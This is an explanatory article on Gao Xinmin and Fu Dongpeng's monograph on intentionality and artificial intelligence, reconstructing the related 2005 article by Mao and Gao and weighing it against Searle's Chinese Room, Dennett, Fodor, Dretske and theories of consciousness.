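# Gao Xinmin and Fu Dongpeng's "Intentionality and Artificial Intelligence" (意向性与人工智能)

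## The book, its authors and the question it asks

*Intentionality and Artificial Intelligence* (意向性与人工智能) is a Chinese philosophical monograph by Gao Xinmin, a philosopher of mind at Central China Normal University in Wuhan, and Fu Dongpeng. Intentionality is the philosophical term for the property of being about something, or directed at it. The book belongs to a long debate over whether a machine's states can have this property in their own right, or only because people interpret them. For example, when a computer prints the word "horse", a reader thinks of an animal, but it is disputed whether anything inside the computer is also about horses.

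Title searches in Chinese, pinyin and English found no catalogue record, table of contents, text or review of the book, so its publisher, year, length and range of theories are unconfirmed. The searches also found nothing on Fu, and how the two authors divided the work is unknown. Only the title, authorship and general subject given here come from the book. The arguments come from Gao's articles, above all Mao Huabin and Gao Xinmin's *从意向性看人工智能的发展方向* ("The direction of AI's development, seen from intentionality", 2005). Mao was a university colleague of Gao's who worked on cognitive science. Nothing in the article can be taken as the book's wording or Fu's opinion.

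Mao and Gao look first for the basic difference between artificial and human intelligence, then for the sources of human intentionality, and then for ways to give it to a computer. They complain that the AI of their day imitated only the functions and operations of human intelligence, without the intentional states that people have. They expected theories of intentionality to show the field where to go next.

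### Aboutness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and to a picture of the mind as a bow that can aim its arrows at different targets. An intention to buy a horse has intentionality, but so do a belief that horses eat hay, a fear of horses and a memory of one. All four are about horses, and the term has little to do with acting on purpose. Whether a computer prints "horse" by design or by accident wouldn't settle whether any of its states is about horses. Intensionality, spelt with an s, is a separate concept, a logical feature of words and sentences. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning, which logicians call a difference of intension.

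The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who revived a medieval idea in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon includes something as its object. A person affirms or denies something in judgment, loves something in love, and desires something in desire. Brentano called this the "intentional inexistence" of the object. Scholars have discussed whether this ambiguous phrase means that the object exists inside the mind, that it need not exist at all, or both. Brentano added that no physical phenomenon shows anything like intentional inexistence. Intentionality thus became the mark of the mental, a property that all mental states and only mental states have.

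Mao and Gao adopt this dividing line. They say that earlier philosophers separated mind from matter by asking whether a thing takes up space or whether it thinks, and that Brentano asked instead whether it has intentionality. They also stress that Brentano left unexplained why mental phenomena have this property when other things lack it, a difficulty some philosophers call "Brentano's problem".

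Brentano claimed that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. If all mental states have it, a machine without intentionality has no mental states. If only mental states have it, a machine that acquired it would have a mind. Philosophers dispute the claim about all mental states, because a pain or a vague low mood does not seem to be about anything. If such states lack an object, a machine without intentionality might still have some kind of mental life, but it could not have belief or understanding, which are at issue when a computer answers a question.

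Aboutness also differs from ordinary physical connections. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano suggested in 1911 that mental reference might be only "quasi-relational", since the thinker alone has to exist. A thermometer reading, by contrast, depends on an actual temperature. Any explanation of aboutness by physical links between a device and its surroundings therefore has to account for thoughts about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Mao and Gao allow for such thoughts when they write that mental content may concern things that exist or things that do not. In their summary of Brentano, they describe the mind as directed at external objects, which is narrower than what he wrote.

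Thoughts about real things are puzzling too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is a state inside her, and she may never have seen Jospin in person, yet it would not be the same belief if it were not about him. It is hard to see how a state inside one person's head can consist partly in a relation to someone elsewhere. A pattern of voltages in a computer that was about horses would raise the same difficulty. Since people can think about things outside them despite this difficulty, the fact that a computer's circuits are all inside it cannot show that it lacks the intentionality people have.

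### Original and derived intentionality

Many things that are not minds seem to be about something. A road sign is about a town, and a sentence in a newspaper is about an election. Philosophers who side with Brentano explain such cases by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality, or aboutness. Original intentionality is aboutness that a state has without needing an interpreter. Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because a mind uses or interprets it, as with ink marks on a page. On this account, words and pictures have content to the extent that people produce them to convey what is in their minds.

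The American philosopher John Searle made the distinction central to his theory. Ronald McIntyre explains in *Searle On Intentionality* that Searle treats the intentionality of speech as derived from the "intrinsic", or original, intentionality of mental states. Searle also denies that the problem of intentionality is fundamentally about language.

Mao and Gao explain the point with an ant whose trail across a beach happens to look like a portrait of Winston Churchill. They write that the ant had no content "Churchill" in mind before it set off and did not consciously direct itself at him, and that its trail resembles him only through our "seeing". A person who draws Churchill has in mind what the drawing is to depict. Mao and Gao conclude that the ant's "portrait" has at most derived intentionality, while the person's intentionality is genuine, original and inherent.

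The difference lies in the makers. Pencil lines on paper are as inert as grooves in sand, and they too owe their content to a mind. The person has a thought about Churchill, which the ant lacks, and that thought has original intentionality. The qualification "at most" is needed because nobody made the trail to depict anyone, so its tie to Churchill is looser than that of a printed word, which a whole community of speakers uses to mean something.

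A computer's printout of "horse" is not an accident of that sort, because engineers built the machine and programmers instructed it so that its output would make sense to readers. This gives the printout plenty of derived intentionality, but it doesn't settle whether the machine contributes any of its own.

The ant example comes from another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, who opened *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with it and drew a more unsettling conclusion. He argued that mental pictures and silently thought words do not refer to anything by their own nature either. If he is right, a Churchill-like image in the artist's mind cannot be what separates the artist from the ant, and a defender of original intentionality needs to explain what does.

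Mao and Gao, following Searle, apply the distinction to natural objects and simple devices as well. They write that clouds, tree rings, thermistors (components whose electrical resistance changes with temperature) and photodiodes (which respond to light) have intentionality only in a metaphorical sense, and that their aboutness comes from the human mind. This is less obvious than in the case of the ant, because the number of rings in a trunk varies with the tree's age whether or not anybody counts them. Someone who sides with Searle has to hold that such a dependable connection is not enough for aboutness. One argument for this is that a belief about a tree's age can be false, whereas the rings cannot be mistaken, even when counting them leads someone to the wrong age.

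The contrast presupposes that somebody has original intentionality, which not every philosopher accepts. In *意向性本体论地位问题的折中解答* (2014) ("A compromise solution to the ontological status of intentionality"), Zhang Yu and Gao described the dispute between eliminativists, who deny that intentionality is real, and realists, who affirm it. They found defects in both positions and thought it more promising to combine the plausible older elements with new ideas. The dispute matters for machines because, if the eliminativists are right, a computer's users have no real intentionality either.

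### Syntax and semantics

Arguments about computers usually restate the problem in terms of syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. Someone who reads that every wug is a dax, and that Tom is a wug, can conclude from the pattern of the sentences alone that Tom is a dax, without knowing what either word means.

Digital computers work entirely on such patterns. In the common ASCII code, the letter h is the string 01101000, and a program can copy, count, compare or replace such strings by rules that depend only on their form. When a person sees the character 马 ("horse"), the image of a horse comes to mind and the person grasps what the word means. Mao and Gao claim that no combination of zeros and ones will produce this.

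The claim depends on the meaning, which is separate from the image. Many people can read "horse" and understand it without picturing one. A picture would not fix the meaning anyway, since the same picture could equally fit "mare" or "animal".

Meaning involves more than pairing a word with an object. On the account that Mao and Gao follow, a sentence has a meaning, a reference (the things it picks out) and truth conditions (what would have to be the case for it to be true). Two names can differ in meaning even when they refer to the same object. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is. A machine that attached every name to the right object would still have to capture the difference between those two beliefs.

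So far this describes how computers work but does not show that they lack semantics. A process can follow formal rules while its symbols mean something, as when a person works through a syllogism whose words they understand. Mao and Gao use Searle's Chinese Room to conclude that computers lack semantics. In this thought experiment, a man follows rules to answer questions in Chinese that he does not understand.

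### Gao's work on intentionality

Gao, a native of Wuhan born in 1957, was a professor and doctoral supervisor at Central China Normal University by 2005. Much of his earlier writing made Western philosophy of mind available to Chinese readers. It includes *Philosophy of Mind* (心灵哲学), a 2002 volume with Chu Zhaohua from which Mao and Gao take a quotation by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Gao and Liu Zhanfeng published an article on intentionality, meaning and content in 2003 and another on the contemporary development of theories of intentionality in 2004. A 2004 grant from China's National Social Science Fund, for a project with the same title as the 2004 article, supported Mao and Gao's paper.

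The paper draws on a wide range of theories for its four pages. Besides Brentano, Searle and Fodor, Mao and Gao use the philosophers Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and Fred Dretske, and they take accounts of how consciousness arises from the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman. The book may cover similar ground at greater length, but this is a guess without its table of contents. It is also unclear where the book falls among Gao's publications. He later returned to both fields with a 2010 survey of modern Western philosophy of mind, written with Shen Xuejun, and a 2017 article on modelling artificial agents, written with Zhang Wenlong.

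From the 2010s Gao also turned to Asian traditions, with a major national grant to compare Eastern and Western philosophy of mind. In *中国心灵哲学的“心理多主论”* ("The theory of multiple mental masters in Chinese philosophy of mind"), Gao (2016) argued that Chinese thinkers generally gave the mind several governing parts, among them the heart-mind, two kinds of soul, the spirit and the self, whereas Western philosophers recognised one. In *佛教心灵哲学重构之我见* ("Our view on reconstructing Buddhist philosophy of mind"), Gao and Hu Shuizhou (2018) criticised some Western scholars of Buddhism for admitting only what fits an analytic framework, and others for counting every Buddhist remark about the mind as philosophy of mind.

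Gao has since called for Chinese research to change direction. In *西方心灵哲学的最新发展、瓶颈问题与国际学术攻关中的中国担当* (2024) ("Recent developments and bottlenecks in Western philosophy of mind, and China's role"), Gao wrote that Chinese philosophers cannot be content to track and review the work of others and should help solve the field's unsolved problems, if necessary through a "conceptual revolution" in how they describe the mind. By that standard the 2005 paper belongs to an earlier phase, because its theories of mind are all Western. Mao and Gao's contribution is to use these theories, first to diagnose what computers lack and then as a guide to building better ones.

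## Why Gao holds that computers lack intentionality of their own

### The Turing test

Mao and Gao begin with the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In their account of this "imitation game", a computer and a person are in one room, and a questioner outside exchanges typed messages with them without seeing or hearing them. Sometimes the computer answers and sometimes the person does, and both evade questions they cannot answer. The computer passes if the questioner has trouble telling whose answers are whose. According to Mao and Gao, Turing would then say that the computer has an intellect no different from a person's and everything it needs to have a mind.

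Turing himself predicted only that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and that people could then speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. The American philosopher Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that Turing set the question of consciousness aside, and that language models already pass undemanding versions of the test. Passing does not establish intentionality, because the questioner sees only the answers and cannot tell whether the machine understood the questions or produced the same answers in some other way.

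### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a story-reading program by Roger Schank's group at Yale. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained stored information about restaurants.

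Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room, knowing no Chinese, and receives three batches of Chinese writing with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions. They call the rules a program and call the symbols he hands back answers. He knows none of this, but in time his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He answers questions about stories in English equally well, but there he knows what the words mean, whereas in Chinese he only follows rules about shapes.

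Mao and Gao tell a simpler version, with boxes of characters as the database and an English instruction book as the program. They leave out the English stories and add a native Chinese speaker who works independently in the same room. Both people receive the same questions and give the same answers, so both would pass the Turing test, but only the native speaker understands Chinese.

Believers in strong AI hold that running the right program is enough for understanding, so a single person who ran the program and understood nothing would refute them. A better program would not avoid this objection, because Searle's Chinese room already supposes that the answers are perfect. Understanding comes in degrees, but that does not avoid the objection either. Searle understands English well, French less well and German even less, but he understands no Chinese at all, and he says the computer understands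 nothing either.

Mao and Gao set out the general argument in three premises:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have content, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.

Gao and Fu conclude that programs are not minds. The Chinese room thought experiment supports the claim that syntax is not enough for meaning, since the man in the room follows all the syntactic rules without understanding what the symbols mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle himself concludes that programs "by themselves" neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. The words "by themselves" matter because Searle thinks that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

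Mao and Gao also draw the stronger conclusion that computers have no intentionality because they perform only syntactic operations. Searle agrees, and says that any intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of their programmers and users. The conclusion that computers have no intentionality requires the further premise that a computer has nothing besides its program that could give its states a meaning.

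### Metaphorical intentionality and consciousness

Simple devices offer some support for that extra premise. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle explains that people extend their own intentionality to tools because tools are extensions of human purposes. The computer scientist John McCarthy took such talk literally and wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle objected that a theory of mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which it cannot do if thermostats have minds too.

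Mao and Gao's own reason for saying that thermistors and photodiodes have only metaphorical intentionality is that these devices have no consciousness. On their account, real intentionality is the directedness of conscious activity at an object. If that is right, a more elaborate device would also lack real intentionality unless it were conscious.

The Chinese Room does not establish this link. The man in the room is fully conscious and is aware of the symbols he handles, but he doesn't know what they mean. His case may show that consciousness is not enough for understanding Chinese, but it cannot show that consciousness is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument gives no direct support to Searle's later emphasis on consciousness. Daniel Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that syntax cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce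 an awareness of meaning. The second could be true even if the first is false.

People are also unconscious of much of what they know at any given moment. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone who knows that pomegranates are red still knows it while thinking about something else. Searle allows for such cases by requiring only that an intentional state could become conscious. Without a similar allowance, Mao and Gao's test would exclude most human beliefs along with the thermistor.

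### Three challenges to symbolic AI

Symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, rests on the hypothesis that the brain is a physical symbol system. Its boldest supporters hold that the mind is to the brain as software is to hardware. Mao and Gao raise three challenges to the idea that such computation amounts to having a mind.

Mao and Gao's mathematical challenge concerns algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures. They write that algorithms cannot represent many things in nature, and that computers cannot cope with exponential explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten turns. But no person can examine that many sequences either, so a good player must have some way of ignoring most of them. Mao and Gao do not show that an algorithm could not do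 the same, and they mention that the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even if they were right about what programs cannot calculate, that would not settle whether a program's symbols mean anything.

The challenge from consciousness is that computers lack the active, creative capacity of humans. People mostly guide their own words and actions through self-awareness, whereas a machine, in Mao and Gao's view, passively does what people have specified beforehand. Programs that learn do not fit this contrast well. By 2016 AlphaGo could defeat the world's best Go players, having trained, according to Schwitzgebel, by playing against itself billions of times. Its engineers specified how it would learn, but not the moves it would make. AlphaGo's success is no evidence that it is conscious, and Schwitzgebel remarks that few people think it is, but it does make passivity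 a poor reason for denying consciousness to machines.

The remaining challenge is based on common sense. Mao and Gao name it after folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. They observe that computers struggle with simple questions and ordinary language that give people no trouble. The hamburger story shows why they chose the name, since the reader has to work out what an angry customer would do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had argued since the 1960s that explicit rules cannot capture this kind of understanding. Negru's *Intentionality and Background* (2013) treats Searle and Dreyfus together as critics of classical AI.

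Language models have removed much of the difficulty with common sense that Mao and Gao described in 2005. Their challenge relies on machines making mistakes, so it weakens as machines make fewer of them. Searle's Chinese Room argument is unaffected, because Searle assumes that the machine answers every question correctly and still denies that it understands. More of the case against machine intentionality therefore has to rely on his argument as machines improve.

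### The systems reply and the robot reply

Supporters of the systems reply accept that the man in Searle's Chinese room understands no Chinese, but claim that the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They challenge the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. If the whole system might understand Chinese, the man's ignorance does not support that premise.

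Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Some supporters reply that a separate subsystem inside the man would understand Chinese. Searle objects that this subsystem would know only which squiggle follows which, whereas the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that the only reason to believe the subsystem understands Chinese is that the answers are right, and whether right answers prove understanding is the point in dispute. One could also describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks a stomach understands anything.

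The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block have argued that memorising the system would not make the man identical to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the result they describe to two persons in a single head. Cole imagines someone asking the room "How tall are you?" in Chinese. The answer would come from the program and its data and would not give Searle's height. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of the language is weak evidence that nobody does.

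Scale is a further problem for Searle's argument. Schwitzgebel estimates that Searle would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to carry out by hand what a current language model does with complex questions and answers. The impression that nobody understands Chinese when a man leafs through a rulebook may be unreliable for a process so much larger. Schwitzgebel does not conclude that the system would understand. Both objections weaken Searle's proof, but neither gives a positive reason to think the room understands.

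Supporters of the robot reply accept that a computer shut up in a room cannot know what "hamburger" means. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that it could see hamburgers, pick them up and connect the word with the thing. They do not dispute any of the three premises, only the extra premise that a computer has nothing besides its program to give its symbols meaning.

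Searle replies by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. Jerry Fodor found this unconvincing. He accepted that running a program is not enough for having beliefs, but argued that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. A connection that passes through a man who doesn't know what he is doing may be the wrong kind, and its failure does not show that every other kind would fail.

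A related objection applies to any running computer, with or without a robot body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a parody by David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by carrying out a recipe. This reasoning fails because carrying out a recipe involves flour and heat as well as words. A running computer is also physical, and its changing voltages have causes and effects. Searle answers that the same program could run on an arrangement of water pipes, so whatever the hardware adds is irrelevant to the program. That is a good reply to someone who thinks the program alone is enough, but it does not show that the hardware and its surroundings add nothing, as Mao and Gao's stronger conclusion requires.

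### Whether human intentionality is original

All these arguments assume that people have original intentionality, which Dennett denies. His example in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) is a coin detector in an American drinks machine. The detector enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter, so its makers can treat that state as meaning "quarter". Someone then moves the machine to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which have the same size, weight and metal. The mechanism is unchanged, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. What the state is about, and when it is in error, depends on the job people have given the machine.

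Dennett applies the same reasoning to people. In his view, natural selection designed human beings as survival machines for their genes. A signal from the inner ear is about the body's position only because it helps the body stay alive. Human intentionality is then derived, just as the coin detector's is. A computer might do much less than a person, but both would have derived intentionality.

Critics object that natural selection is not a designer and has no intentions. Derived intentionality must come from a mind, and no mind gave humans theirs, so human intentionality would be original despite its long history. A defender of Dennett could answer that if a mindless process can produce original intentionality, it is less clear why engineering never could.

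Mao and Gao cite Dennett and Donald Davidson with approval for the view that mental states depend on interpretation. They compare beliefs to the lines of latitude and longitude that people impose on the Earth to describe it. For example, an observer who sees someone leave home with an umbrella takes that person to believe it will rain. In Mao and Gao's summary, people count as having mental states because others apply an interpretive theory to them, not because they really have minds.

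The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. Lines of latitude are not physical features of the ground, but a map that puts Wuhan in the southern hemisphere is still wrong. Similarly, interpretation could supply the terms for describing people while the facts about them make some descriptions correct. Laurier defends the stronger reading in *Mind, Davidson and Reality*, arguing that most forms of realism about intentional states are almost trivially false.

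Mao and Gao have some reason to group these philosophers with Searle. Ambrus (2013) describes Davidson and Dennett as interpretationists, who accept that no one can reduce talk of meaning and belief to purely physical terms. Someone who thinks that intentionality separates mind from matter can agree with that. Davidson and Dennett disagree with Searle about where intentionality comes from. Searle insists that the line between the mental and the nonmental "cannot be just in the eye of the beholder", because otherwise anyone could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

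If interpretation gives people beliefs, a machine could acquire them in the same way. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot that keeps track of its surroundings and pursues goals. In practice, people will find it hard not to say that the robot "thinks" the pills are in Drawer A. For Dennett, a machine has intentionality when such explanations predict what it does, and people have the same kind of intentionality. Mao and Gao can call the computer's intentionality metaphorical only if human intentionality is real, but it is not real on the view they take from Davidson and Dennett.

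Mao and Gao's use of folk psychology is also circular. They call it a source of human intentionality, since it gives people a theory for interpreting one another. But an observer who interprets the man with the umbrella already has a belief about him. If that belief needs another interpreter, the explanation never ends, and if it doesn't need one, some intentionality doesn't come from interpretation.

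Mao and Gao may have been misled about how far Dennett agreed with Searle. They quote Dennett as denying that a suitably programmed computer really has cognitive states and can thereby explain human cognition. The quoted words are probably Searle's, since they closely match his definition of strong AI in his 1980 article. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter reprinted that article in *The Mind's I*, and Mao and Gao cite the Chinese edition of this anthology as their source. Dennett himself thought programming "is precisely what could give something a mind", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, although he doubted that the right programs could in practice run on anything except organic brains.

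Gao could ease the conflict by treating the two sides as answers to different questions. Mendelovici and Bourget (2023), in *Facing up to the problem of intentionality*, separate the "hard" problem of explaining aboutness itself from easier problems, including those about the beliefs and desires of folk psychology. Gao could then follow Searle on what aboutness is, and use Davidson and Dennett only to explain how people ascribe beliefs to each other. But he would have to give up Dennett's central claim that there is no original intentionality left to explain.

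Zhang and Gao took a different approach in 2014, seeking a compromise between realism about intentionality and eliminativism. They report that the compromise theories they favour take several forms, but all depend on reinterpreting ontological concepts such as "substance" and "existence". A philosopher might say, for instance, that beliefs exist as patterns in what people do and say, not as objects inside the head. The philosopher could then agree with eliminativists that no such objects exist and still agree with realists that people have beliefs.

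A compromise of this kind could answer the claim that human beliefs are mere projections, but it would not by itself separate people from computers. If beliefs exist as patterns in behaviour, a machine whose behaviour shows the same patterns has beliefs in the same sense, and Searle's Chinese room argument could not prove otherwise. To exclude the machine, Gao would have to add another condition. Consciousness is an obvious candidate, and it already appears in the 2005 article. Dennett would reject this condition because he considers the emphasis on consciousness a basic mistake about the mind.

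## What a machine would need to have intentionality of its own

Mao and Gao leave open the possibility that machines could have intentionality. They trace human intentionality to four sources: an inner language whose symbols have meaning, the everyday ability to explain what others do, the selection of one meaning from a signal that carries many pieces of information, and consciousness. They want AI to reproduce all four.

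Mao and Gao agree with Searle about what programs cannot do, but they also quote a more hopeful passage from the British philosopher Margaret Boden's anthology on the philosophy of AI. According to the passage, once people understand how the brain generates intentionality, computers could use the same kind of information processing. Searle would object that processing information is all a program does. If he is right, the proposal depends on what else Mao and Gao would put into the machine.

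### Inner symbols that have meaning

Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner system of symbols, the language of thought, rather than in Chinese or English. These symbols combine into mental sentences. Believing that it will rain and fearing that it will rain are different relations to the same mental sentence, which means "it will rain". Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes. The theory would explain how a physical brain can reason. The brain would process mental sentences by their form, as a computer processes symbols, and the forms would be arranged so that true sentences tend to lead to other true ones.

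Mao and Gao trace the mind's intentionality to the meaning of these mental symbols. They argue that people cannot think directly in Chinese or English because sounds and written shapes are material and cannot enter the mind. This is a weak reason, since Fodor's mental symbols would be brain states and therefore material too.

The larger difficulty is explaining what gives a mental symbol its meaning. Mao and Gao treat this meaning as irreducible, but Fodor tried to explain it through the connections a brain state must have with the world to represent anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Roughly, he held that a mental symbol means "horse" because horses cause it. A cow seen on a dark night may cause it too, but only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows never did. A machine's symbols could be related to their causes in the same way.

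Mao and Gao add that people know what would make a sentence true. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Such a statement is more informative when it uses two languages, because it no longer seems to repeat itself. An English speaker who reads that "雪是白的" is true if and only if snow is white learns what the Chinese sentence means.

Readers can learn this only if they already understand the English half. If the man in Searle's Chinese Room found that line in his rulebook, he would understand one Chinese sentence, but he would learn nothing if the whole line were in Chinese. For a computer that does not yet understand any language, both halves are strings of symbols, so storing a truth theory would only give it more symbols.

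But Mao and Gao describe more than storage, since they say that a person who meets a symbol can connect it with the relevant object. The symbol grounding problem is how to give a machine's symbols such a connection. In one approach, researchers show a robot an object from several angles while telling it the object's name. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that some existing programs already understood words, because the programs had learned to associate the words with things they detected through sensors. Searle's answer to the robot reply would apply here too, but it assumes that a causal connection with an object contributes nothing to meaning.

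*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) argues more boldly that objects and events can have meaning for a program itself, not just for an observer. Several of its arguments rely on the view that simple living things without consciousness, like programs, only follow rules. If sugar can mean something to a bacterium, for instance, an input could mean something to a program. But someone who denies that a thermistor's states are about temperature may also deny that a bacterium's response to sugar is about sugar.

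### Explaining other people

Mao and Gao describe folk psychology as a resource that every normal person has and few people notice. It includes the assumptions that people have minds, that they are rational enough to be predictable, that their mental states have causes and effects, and that one person can know what another thinks. The observer who sees a man leave home with an umbrella relies on these assumptions.

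A machine would need something like folk psychology to deal with people, but that does not make folk psychology a source of intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* calls beliefs about other beliefs "higher-order intentionality". In 1978, the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. A chimpanzee without one could still have beliefs about fruit, and a machine could likewise have states about its surroundings before it had any theory about people.

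Mao and Gao also want folk psychology to help a computer understand its environment. It could help the computer understand people and what they are trying to do, but not physical facts, such as that ice is slippery.

Engineers have since used the vocabulary of folk psychology extensively. Hao Yijiang (2024), in *信念-愿望-意图逻辑的哲学基础* ("The philosophical foundations of belief-desire-intention logic"), explains that the concepts of belief and intention are central to the design of autonomous agents and that both come from the philosophy of mind. Gao wrote about modelling such agents in his 2017 article with Zhang Wenlong.

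Hao distinguishes beliefs from intentions by their direction of fit. An agent tries to change its beliefs to match the world and to change the world to match its intentions. A robot that believes a door is shut should drop that belief when the door opens. If it intends to open the door, it should act until the door is open. Hao adds that agents with limited resources usually make partial plans, and that their intentions help them decide which options are relevant.

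Direction of fit requires a robot's belief about a door to change when the door does, so the robot needs some way to detect the door and correct its mistakes. A programmer can't make a piece of data about a door just by labeling it "belief", because the label only helps people read the program.

### Choosing one meaning from a signal

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with the information that one event carries about another. By his definition, a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone.

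One piece of information can be nested in another. Mao and Gao's example is a ringing doorbell, which they say carries physical, electrical, social and interpersonal information. Suppose that the bell works properly and that only visitors ever press the button. The ring then carries at least these pieces of information:

- Current is flowing through the bell's circuit.
- The button is down, which has closed the circuit.
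- A visitor is at the door and wants someone to answer.

The ring guarantees that current is flowing, the current guarantees that the button is down, and the button guarantees that there is a visitor. But a person expecting guests concludes only that someone is at the door, while an electrician who has just repaired the bell may think only about the current. The ring carries the same information for both of them, but they form different beliefs.

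Mao and Gao say that computers lack this "wisdom of ignoring" (忽略的智慧), and that perhaps only intentionality can explain the difference. But designers can easily build a machine that ignores information. A doorbell that sends the message "Someone is at the door" to its owner's phone leaves out everything about the electric current. Its designers chose that message, so the message has only derived intentionality. To have original intentionality, the machine would have to make the selection itself.

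According to Dretske, this happens in animals and people through learning. With experience, an inner state comes to respond to one particular piece of information and to guide behaviour accordingly. Later, the same state can occur without that information, which gives it a capacity for error that tree rings lack. For example, if a short circuit rings the doorbell, the ring does not carry the information that someone is at the door, but the person inside still believes someone is there.

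Dretske's account of meaning does not require consciousness. He later tried to explain conscious experience itself as a kind of representation, which reverses the order that Mao and Gao prefer. His account also doesn't exclude machines, provided that they learn, though it may be hard to tell what a machine has learned. A network trained on photographs of horses in fields might learn to respond to the grass. The trainers could test this with pictures of horses on a beach, but a critic might say that they were still choosing what the network's states should mean. Yet adults also correct children who call a cow a horse, and few people conclude that children's thoughts have only derived intentionality.

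### Consciousness and the brain

Mao and Gao nevertheless hold that intentionality cannot exist without consciousness. They use the theories of Gerald Edelman and Francis Crick to explain how a brain becomes conscious.

As Gao and Fu summarize Edelman's theory, conscious experience requires groups of neurons in many parts of the brain to interact rapidly through "re-entry", passing signals back and forth. Their patterns of activity must also keep changing and differ enough from one another. Even a very active brain would not meet this condition if all its neurons fired together in one repeated pattern.

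Crick concentrated on vision. When a brown horse runs past a green gate, separate pathways in the brain handle shape, colour, movement and depth. Something has to combine their results so that the person sees a brown horse and a green gate, not a green horse and a brown gate. Mao and Gao report Crick's suggestion that neurons achieve this "binding" by oscillating 35 to 40 times a second.

Both theories concern how activity across the brain becomes a single conscious experience. Binding might explain why we experience brown as the horse's color, but it does not explain why any of this activity is about a horse. Mao and Gao therefore need a further argument that a conscious state is about something because it is conscious.

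Some philosophers accept such a connection. Terence Horgan (2013), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that original intentionality requires states with a felt character that is itself directed at something. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a person is asked to add 5 and 7 and answers 12, but consciously experiences hearing and understanding "10 and 14". If the person's brain otherwise does everything needed to add 5 and 7, the experience seems to have little to do with what the answer means. Horgan could reply that the person misunderstood the question and gave the right answer anyway. The example shows that the matter would be hard to settle by observing behaviour, and someone building a machine would face the same problem.

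### Brain-like networks in an environment

On the engineering side, Mao and Gao propose moving from symbolic AI to connectionism. Symbolic AI, on their account, treats the brain as a "black box", so the hardware does not matter. Connectionists copy the brain's structure, and many think the hardware matters. Their networks consist of simple units that send signals to one another through connections of different strengths, which training adjusts. A network can represent a horse by a pattern of activity across many units rather than by a single symbol.

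The ideal machine would be an artificial network modelled on the human brain, with large loops of connections that allow re-entry. Mao and Gao expect these loops to produce a "dynamic core", Edelman's term for a changing cluster of neurons that interact strongly with one another, and consciousness to arise from it. The machine would also need a truth theory, some folk psychology, the ability to select meaningful information and a connection to its environment. Mao and Gao complain that most computers used for such models had no contact with the world beyond the programmer's keyboard.

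The parts of this proposal are hard to reconcile. Fodor's language of thought consists of symbols with a grammar, and many connectionists developed their networks as an alternative to such symbols. A network could still implement a language of thought, but Mao and Gao do not explain how theirs would do so.

The hardware is a bigger problem. Neural networks usually run as programs on ordinary digital computers, which store the strength of every connection as zeros and ones. If Mao and Gao are right that zeros and ones can never produce the meaning of "horse", such a network cannot produce it either, however closely it follows the brain's design. Mao and Gao would have to build the loops in physical hardware, like the brain's, or give up the claim that zeros and ones can never produce meaning.

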